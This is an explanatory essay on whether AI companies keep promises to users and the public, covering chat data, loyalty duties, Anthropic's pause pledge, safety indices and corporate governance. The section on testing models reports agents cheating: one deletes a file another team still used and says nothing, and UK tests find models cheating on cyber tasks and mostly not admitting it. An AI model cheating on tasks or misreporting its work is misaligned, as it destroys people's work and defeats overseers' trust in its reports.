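Developers can use conversations to improve their models, because chats show what people want and where answers fail. The most useful chats may be very private. For example, a patient who explains at length why an answer about her symptoms missed the point gives the developer valuable feedback along with part of her medical history. The company benefits from keeping the chat, though deleting it would be safest for her. Deleting it after a model has been trained on it may not help, because the model retains what it learned and can occasionally reproduce rare passages.

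Companies can also use chats to target ads elsewhere. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots, so Meta can profit from the conversation even if its AI's advice is impartial. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to target ads.

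Other companies may learn about a conversation too. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) entered a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded where the web traffic went. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party, though that count includes technical identifiers as well as text. Three sent readable snippets of both prompts and answers to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did. Some chatbots also shared scrambled email addresses, which can still help an advertising firm recognise the same person on another site.

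The conflict is sharpest when a company runs out of money. A bankrupt company normally sells its assets to pay its creditors. If it made an AI companion app, one of its most valuable assets might be a huge store of users' intimate conversations.

Suppose bidders would pay $20 million for the app alone and $30 million for the app with its users' chats. Deleting the chats would cost the creditors $10 million, so the creditors would want them sold, whatever the company had intended.

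Excluding children's data from such a sale would protect children, but the data of adults who had confided in an AI companion would still pass to a company they did not choose. Even users who had judged the old owner's motives correctly could not assume the new owner shared them. A developer could reduce this risk by deleting chats after a short time, so that it would have fewer to sell.

### Should developers owe users loyalty?

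Doctors, lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the people who depend on them ahead of their own. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants have such a duty too. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, users cannot check this or protect themselves, and they come to rely on the assistant over time. For the duty to exist, Lange says, the developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, because employers have power over employees without being their fiduciaries. A developer can undertake this by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned, and so invites people to rely on it. The small print does not necessarily cancel that undertaking.

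Asking an assistant a single question about train times would not create these duties. But Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant would meet the conditions for them if someone used it for months and entrusted it with personal information, which would cover much ordinary use. When one company trains the model and another deploys it, each owes duties for the part it controls.

Lange lists four duties for developers. Care requires them to look for harms that users can't see, candour requires them to tell users about important changes, and good faith requires them to change the assistant only for purposes that fit what users reasonably expect. The fourth duty, loyalty, bears most directly on conflicts of interest. It would let a developer make a profit, for example by charging for the assistant, but would forbid it to put its own interests or a third party's ahead of the user's.

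Accepting the payment from the €120 hotel would therefore be a breach even if that hotel were the better choice. Lange compares this to a trustee investing a client's money in a venture she profits from, which is wrong even if the venture succeeds. A major advantage of the proposal is that users would not have to prove that the advice harmed them.

A developer would have to eliminate a conflict where it can and otherwise neutralise it, for instance by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and by letting independent reviewers examine the training. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity that causes the conflict. By this standard, Anthropic has eliminated the advertising conflict, while OpenAI's separate ad system is an attempt to neutralise it. Lange doubts that companies can yet neutralise the conflict over engagement, because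 they often optimise the model partly for engagement.

A duty of loyalty to users can coexist with the duties that directors already owe to the company and its shareholders. Investment firms have shareholders too, and still owe loyalty to their clients. The duty to users would limit how a developer may earn money, as other laws do, and would apply whether or not the company is a public benefit corporation. A more serious difficulty is practical, because if most of a company's revenue came from a conflict of interest, a duty to end the conflict would amount to a ban on its business.

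Another objection concerns users who want to harm others. A stalker might demand that a loyal assistant help find a victim's new address. Existing professions already limit what they will do for a client. A lawyer, for example, may defend a burglar but may not help plan the burglary. Lawful disputes are harder, because a landlord and a tenant may ask the same assistant for help against each other. A law firm would normally refuse to represent both, but an assistant with a billion users cannot avoid such cases. Lange leaves them for later work.

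Enforcing a duty of loyalty may be the hardest problem. A breach lies in the developer's reasons for a decision, which only internal records would reveal. The loss to each user may also be too small, say €20, to justify hiring a lawyer. Lange notes that Khan and Pozen raised concerns about enforcement in 2019, when they criticised a broader proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. They also feared that the label would displace stronger measures. Lange replies that these duties should add to regulation, not replace it, and concentrates on how companies organise themselves instead of on lawsuits. That approach leaves much of the work to the companies that have the conflict. A specific rule, such as a ban on taking payment for recommendations, would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, but it would not cover conflicts that nobody had thought of.

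### When competition protects users

The main argument against new duties is that developers already have good reasons to serve their users. Manzini and colleagues accept that companies want people to adopt their products and stay loyal. A user who dislikes ads in ChatGPT can switch to Claude. That risk may help explain why OpenAI labels its ads and lets people turn them off.

This works best for faults that users can see. For hidden ones, let *G* be what a company gains from steering its users, *q* the chance that the public finds out, and *V* the value of the business it would then lose. Steering pays when

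*G* > *qV*

If a company would gain $200 million by steering users with biased recommendations and lose $10 billion if caught, it can expect to profit as long as the chance of getting caught is below 2%. A user who compares prices may catch one bad recommendation but can't tell whether it came from bias or an ordinary mistake. Researchers can detect bias by testing thousands of recommendations, so regular outside tests would raise the chance of getting caught and make honesty more profitable than steering.

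Reputation also protects users less when *V* is small. This happens when people can't easily leave, as with WhatsApp, when every rival has the same conflict, or when some users can't afford the only assistants without ads. *V* is near zero for a company that is about to shut down, because it has little future business left to protect if its users' chats come up for sale.

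## Do AI companies keep their promises, and can outsiders tell?

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily made eight public promises to the White House. They agreed, for example, to test their models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the models from theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, the last of which was Apple.

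In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score each company's public disclosures for evidence that it had kept the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was only a little over half. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and each scored at least 60%.

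The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which is different from finding that a company left its weights unprotected. How much silence reveals depends on how many of the companies that keep a promise would publish the proof. Suppose that 70% of companies protect their weights well, but only 30% of those publish anything about it. The chance that a silent company protects its weights is then

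0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3) ≈ 0.62

So silence lowers the estimate only from 70% to 62%. The companies also promised to encourage outsiders to report faults, and a reward for reporting works only if people hear about it. If 95% of the companies that offer a reward announce it, the same calculation puts the chance that a silent company offers one at only 10%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a low score for security is weaker evidence than a low score for something companies would normally publicise. A company with good reason to keep its defences secret could still let an outside body inspect them and publish only the verdict.

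More than two years after the first promises, it was still hard to tell from public information what most of the companies had done to keep them. Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the commitments themselves. The wording was often vague. For instance, the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity, which any firm with a security budget already does. The White House also created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public.

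Later commitments have been somewhat better. Wang and colleagues found that the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse included some of the features they recommend. In September 2026, AI companies signed another set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Because of that deadline, anyone can ask each company in January who its auditor is.

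### The pledge to pause

A promise to stop developing a product is probably the most expensive promise for a developer to keep. Several companies made similar promises in their safety frameworks, the published policies describing which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if they appear. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic's case is the easiest to follow because the company published its reasons in detail.

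Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up. Although this wording makes the pause only an implicit requirement, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe it as a commitment to pause. They consider the policy's 2026 revision the most significant so far.

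Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations, which are more demanding, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For the most advanced systems, there is a large difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it commits to do on its own. Once AI can dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage is a list of projects, such as keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic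 does not guarantee that these projects will make such a system safe, but it promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) explains that the old policy partly worked. It led the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the capability levels, which Anthropic had expected to act as clear alarms, turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

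Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act by the time the highest levels came near, but the US government mostly had not. One company may be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

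The central argument concerns competition. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. To see what this argument needs, let *r* be the risk of catastrophe that Anthropic's own models add. Let *x* be the amount by which the risk from everyone else rises if Anthropic falls behind. Pausing alone makes the world safer when

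*r* > *x*

Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point of risk and everyone else's add 4. If a pause by Anthropic raised the others' risk by half a point, the total would fall from 5 to 4.5. If it raised their risk by 2 points, the total would rise to 6. Anthropic is worried about the second case, but when it announced the change, it gave no figure for its own models' risk or for how much a pause would raise the others'. It is also not a neutral judge of how much worse the industry would be without it.

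The argument could still be right. The old pledge ignored what competitors did, and stopping alone would surely achieve nothing in some situations. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It could have kept the pledge and added an exception for that situation, with an outside body to decide when the exception applied. Under the new policy, Anthropic may continue by default, and the stricter standard would bind it only if competitors behaved well.

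In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless. A critic commenting on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said the policy was binding. He said they had contrasted it with vaguer promises and told him he should hold Anthropic to this one. He was replying to a passage that accepts Anthropic's responsibility for that impression.

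Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the company's new system as a more flexible alternative to being tied to the mast. The image comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because he could not untie himself, but Anthropic could always change its earlier policy, which it had called a living document from the start and had already revised several times.

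On a strict reading, Anthropic withdrew a promise instead of breaking it. For outsiders the difference is small. A pledge to pause has no effect while pausing is unnecessary, so a company that can cancel the pledge as the danger approaches has promised very little. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year that a company will weaken a given pledge. The chance that a pledge about a danger four years away will still stand when the danger arrives is

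0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

People who relied on what employees told them also have a fair complaint, even if the written policy allowed for changes. They had less reason to look for other protection, such as a law, while they believed the company had made a binding commitment.

In return, outsiders got some smaller promises that are easier to check. Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone can see whether it does. It will also grade its own progress towards a list of public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this. The terms also keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after Version 3.0, so anyone who relies on the policy has to keep rereading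 it.

### A six-week delay

Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic did a small version of what the pledge had described. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision.

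Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said he would extend the training delay if necessary.

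Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and his colleagues used their model of AI progress to estimate how long the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate, reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, though they think this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving existing models in the meantime, and by January they will have better methods to use in the run.

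Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research, because the wait would apply again to every important new model. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

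Amodei argues that six weeks is a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if, as forecast, the delay slows Anthropic's progress by only a few days, it probably also shortens the company's lead by only a few days, and a much less careful company could make the same gesture without losing much. Moving 100 skilled people to other work is likely to be a bigger sacrifice, so it is better evidence of good intentions, but outsiders can't see who works on what.

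The delay may still be worthwhile. Its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on protecting the weights could prevent a theft even if the delay hardly slows AI down. The forecast doesn't measure that benefit. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic's security was like in November and what had changed by January to judge it.

They would also need to know that the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would now use its computing power for the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose such a trick. Neither could check, because Anthropic had published no schedule in advance and Amodei announced the delay after it had begun, so there was no earlier promise to compare it with. The 14-day wait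 is more precise, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and knows when their training ended.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also reports that it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, as it promised earlier that autumn. Such access could settle the question about the delay. For now, people who believe in the delay are mostly trusting Amodei, who announced it less than two weeks after his company's stock market debut but has a lot to lose if an employee contradicts him.

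### Grading nine companies

Few people have time to compare companies' safety policies, so several groups publish ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, issues its AI Safety Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from whether a developer tests for dangerous abilities to how it protects employees who report problems.

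The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public sources, such as company policies, benchmark results and news reports, and some came from a survey that the institute sent to the companies. Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave each company letter grades in the domains the experts knew best. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. The table shows the overall results and three of the domains.

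| Company | Overall | Score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
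| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

None of the nine companies got better than a D+ for existential safety, which means preparing for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. All nine did better at sharing information.

Someone choosing an assistant today may care most about current harms, a category that covers safety benchmark results, respect for privacy and serious incidents. Meta ranks fourth overall but gets a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that rank below it overall, each get a C-. Meta's overall rank depends on its higher grades in other categories, such as a C- for its safety framework.

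The index has several strengths. The reviewers grade against absolute standards, so all nine companies could fail. The institute publishes the evidence and the companies' survey answers. It also kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes changes over time easier to see. For example, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, xAI fell from a D to an F, and Meta rose from a D to a D+.

### What the grades leave out

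The institute admits that it can't independently verify what companies say, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also struggles to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. This is a serious weakness in its index, because the institute itself found stated commitments to be an unreliable guide to actual practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. News reports and outside benchmarks help fill the gap, but journalists mostly cover a company after something has gone wrong.

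Reviewers also decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. Suppose a company does very well on safety benchmarks, worth a 4.0, but badly in handling incidents, worth a 1.0. A reviewer who gives the benchmarks 80% of the weight arrives at

0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 3.4

or roughly a B+. A reviewer who reverses the weights gets 1.6, close to a C-. Both may have read the evidence in exactly the same way. The published average would be 2.5, and readers couldn't tell whether the panel agreed on a middling grade or disagreed sharply, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. There is a good case for expert judgment here, since fixed weights would make it easier for companies to collect points on trivial indicators. The institute could still publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

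One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in information sharing equally, going from no credit to full credit on this one would change the overall score by at most

4 × 1/10 × 1/6 ≈ 0.07

That hardly matters for Anthropic or Mistral. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored only 0.01 apart, and only Z.ai answered, so this one indicator could have decided which of them came fifth.

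Answering the survey probably also helps a company on other indicators, because its answers count as evidence for them. The five companies that responded have the five highest scores. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering them may raise the grade, and the published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. This was the first time since the index began that xAI did not submit the survey, and its grade fell, but the reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

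Another indicator credits companies for endorsing a statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company might reasonably oppose the ban and still run its tests honestly, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the institute, which also grades the companies. The indicator has little effect on the overall score, for the same reason as the survey, but dropping both would make the index more credible.

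A company can also withdraw a promise without its grade changing. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from the pause pledge, and reviewers complained that companies across the industry were moving the goalposts. Anthropic still kept its overall C+ and received the best grade for its safety framework, a B-. The grades are defensible because the rest of the framework was more detailed than its rivals', but someone who followed only the grades would not have known about the retreat.

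### Counting disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures only how much developers disclose about the data and computing power they use to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier.

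Each of the 100 indicators is met if the developer has disclosed a particular piece of information, so two people who read the same documents should usually reach similar scores, and the result depends less on a reviewer's taste than a letter grade does. But counting every disclosure equally is also a choice of weights, and a user worried about privacy may care far more about what happens to conversations than about how much electricity the training used.

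The fall from 58 to 40 is also hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues introduced new indicators and graded several companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. These changes account for some of the decline. Measuring how much the industry itself changed would require scoring the companies that appeared in both editions on the same indicators for both years.

More importantly, a developer can score well by being open about bad practices. A company that publishes the results of a test its model failed gets as much credit for disclosure as one whose model passed. A transparency index should work this way, because otherwise companies would hide bad results. IBM's 95 therefore shows that outsiders have a lot of information for judging IBM's practices, but it doesn't measure how good those practices are.

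The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies disclose enough to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to lead. If so, an index can set a minimum level of disclosure but gives the largest developers little reason to exceed it. Some laws now require safety frameworks, which may raise that minimum.

### Testing what the models do

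Outsiders can also test the products directly. Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests at the start of December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A user who saw only that the task was complete would have thought the agent had done well.

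Cheating rates vary widely between models from the same company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two Google models at the extremes. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran every version of a scenario five times. Repeated runs of one scenario may all turn out the same way, so it is safest to treat the test as only 25 observations. The standard error, a measure of how far a result may be off by chance, is then

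√(*p*(1 − *p*)/25)

where *p* is the share of runs with cheating. This gives about 5 percentage points for Neon and 10 for Flash, or 11 for the difference between them. The actual difference is almost 55 points, nearly five times as large. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, and nobody should choose Astra over Sol because of a gap of 0.3 points.

A company's grade therefore does not carry over to each of its products. Google DeepMind's C from the Future of Life Institute would cover both Neon and Flash, though Flash cheated almost eight times as often. OpenAI also got a C, and Astra cheated a tenth as often as Neon. The comparison is slightly unfair to the index, because its evidence ended in June and Neon and Astra came out in November. But that delay is part of the problem, because a company can release several models between editions, and those models are what people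 use.

The grade is still useful because it covers things that a test of a finished model can't measure, such as whether employees can safely report problems and whether the company has a plan for dangers it hasn't met yet. A company whose model has a low cheating rate could still release the next one without testing it.

Behaviour tests also have to match the task. Someone who wants an agent to tidy up files should care about cheating, while someone who asks about a health worry should care more about sycophancy. Gray Swan tests separately for sycophancy and for dark patterns (tricks that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make). A patient would have learned little about either from Gemini 4 Hydrogen's cheating score of 18.6%. The model scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns.

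Cawley (2026) gives the reason to care about cheating on small tasks in the title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This is plausible because the same training shapes a model's behaviour on small and large tasks. But an agent might take a shortcut with a temporary file and still ask before moving someone's savings. To find out, researchers would need to test the same models on both kinds of task and see whether those that cheat more on small tasks also behave worse on large ones.

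Low rates in one test don't guarantee low rates elsewhere, either. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. Asking an assistant about its own work may therefore not reveal whether it cheated.

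Gray Swan sells security services to companies that use or develop AI. Alarming results could help it find customers, but it might also hesitate to embarrass existing ones. The tracker's list of changes even includes results for a version of the Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". None of this shows that its figures are biased, and the company says it publishes every result, along with its methods and a policy on independence.

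But outsiders can't rerun the whole test, because Gray Swan keeps the questions private. It has a good reason, since developers could otherwise train their models on the questions and get excellent scores without improving anything else. Gray Swan could still solve most of the problem of outside checking by giving a random sample of the questions to a second laboratory, perhaps at a university, which would run them and publish its own figures. If that laboratory also found a gap of about 55 points between Neon and Flash, it would matter much less who Gray Swan's customers are.

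## Can a company's own structure and staff hold it to its word?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. Directors and trustees can see plans that outsiders can't, and employees often learn of a problem before either. Whether these insiders protect anyone depends on their power to refuse what the company's leaders want, and on whether they have ever used it when doing so cost the company money.

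### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a kind of for-profit company under the law of the US state of Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, states the company's public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

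Suppose delaying a model for safety tests would cost $500 million. The directors can choose the delay without breaching their duty to shareholders. But the law doesn't fix how much each interest counts, so they can usually release the model on schedule instead and explain that they weighed the risks. Delaware courts generally accept such a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and chose something a sensible person could approve.

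Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, which would make 2% worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would make a suit much more feasible if the company were listed. Because users can't bring such a suit, the Raine family could sue OpenAI over an allegedly defective product, but not for giving their son's interests too little weight. Shareholders may also want more profit instead of more caution, so the legal form mostly just allows directors to be careful.

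### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work) benefits all of humanity. It later added a business, which the nonprofit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023, that board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

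After OpenAI's directors fired Altman, investors objected and nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave. He returned within days, and most of those directors left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it against the company's commercial interest, but couldn't keep him out. Much of the company's value lay in employees who could take their skills elsewhere. Still, the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model. The directors never explained the firing to staff in detail, and the employees who rebelled might have supported delaying a model if they had seen alarming test results.

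### Who can halt a release at OpenAI

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove any of its directors.

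The attorneys general could demand this because OpenAI was a charity. As Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains, Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in this case are all of humanity. No official has that role for an ordinary public benefit corporation. The two offices agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions:

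- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
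- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a new mission or a change of control.

The first condition removes the balancing problem only for decisions that count as safety or security. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it did not treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch. If managers can still classify such a flaw as a personality issue, this stricter condition may never apply to it.

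The committee's power is also a veto, so a release can go ahead unless the committee steps in. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses the risks and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough. The committee has to know about a problem before launch to use its veto in time. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) helps by giving the committee's chair information, and San Francisco's Superior Court can settle disputes about the agreement's terms.

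Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the foundation's board at first had the same members as the company board it was supposed to supervise, except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. Page Hedley, a former employee who campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out that this undermined the foundation's power to fire directors, since they would have had to fire themselves. In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's. Delaware had required the foundation to have two directors who weren't on the company's board within a year, and Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. California's agreement calls for one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only the nonprofit. Christiano wasn't a director when OpenAI signed it, so his appointment alone doesn't meet the literal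 wording.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign Not for Private Gain, counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

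In one possible counterexample, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if a model's abilities outpaced safety work. The delay went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest and deserves credit. But Altman's explanation doesn't make clear whether the committee required the delay or management chose it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the committee's decisions, including the releases it reviewed and allowed.

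The strongest evidence that OpenAI's structure can change a decision is that in 2025 the company gave up a plan to loosen its nonprofit's control after two public officials intervened. OpenAI's charitable status gave the officials grounds to intervene, but the pressure came from outside the company.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, tried to enforce its original mission in court. He accused OpenAI of betraying a charitable trust and enriching its commercial arm. On 18 May 2026, a jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed the claims and said there was plenty of evidence for the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026). The jurors answered only questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), so the verdict doesn't clear OpenAI of the accusations. Musk promised to appeal.

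### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which never had a nonprofit parent, set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It had concluded that being a public benefit corporation would let its directors weigh the public interest but would not make them answer to the public. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A special share, Class T, lets them elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

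As of October 2026, one of the five trustee seats was empty. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Such a body may be able to notice that a chief executive is hiding something, but judging whether a model's safety tests were adequate takes different skills.

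The trust can't directly halt a release. If Anthropic's management wanted to launch a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could press the four directors they had chosen, and replace them if they refused to act. The board would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That could take weeks, while a launch takes a day. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that management leave such a decision to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of two directors whom the trust elected, but on paper OpenAI's committee has the clearer power to stop a particular model.

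Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Just before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders would have needed that agreement to know how easily investors could dismantle the trust.

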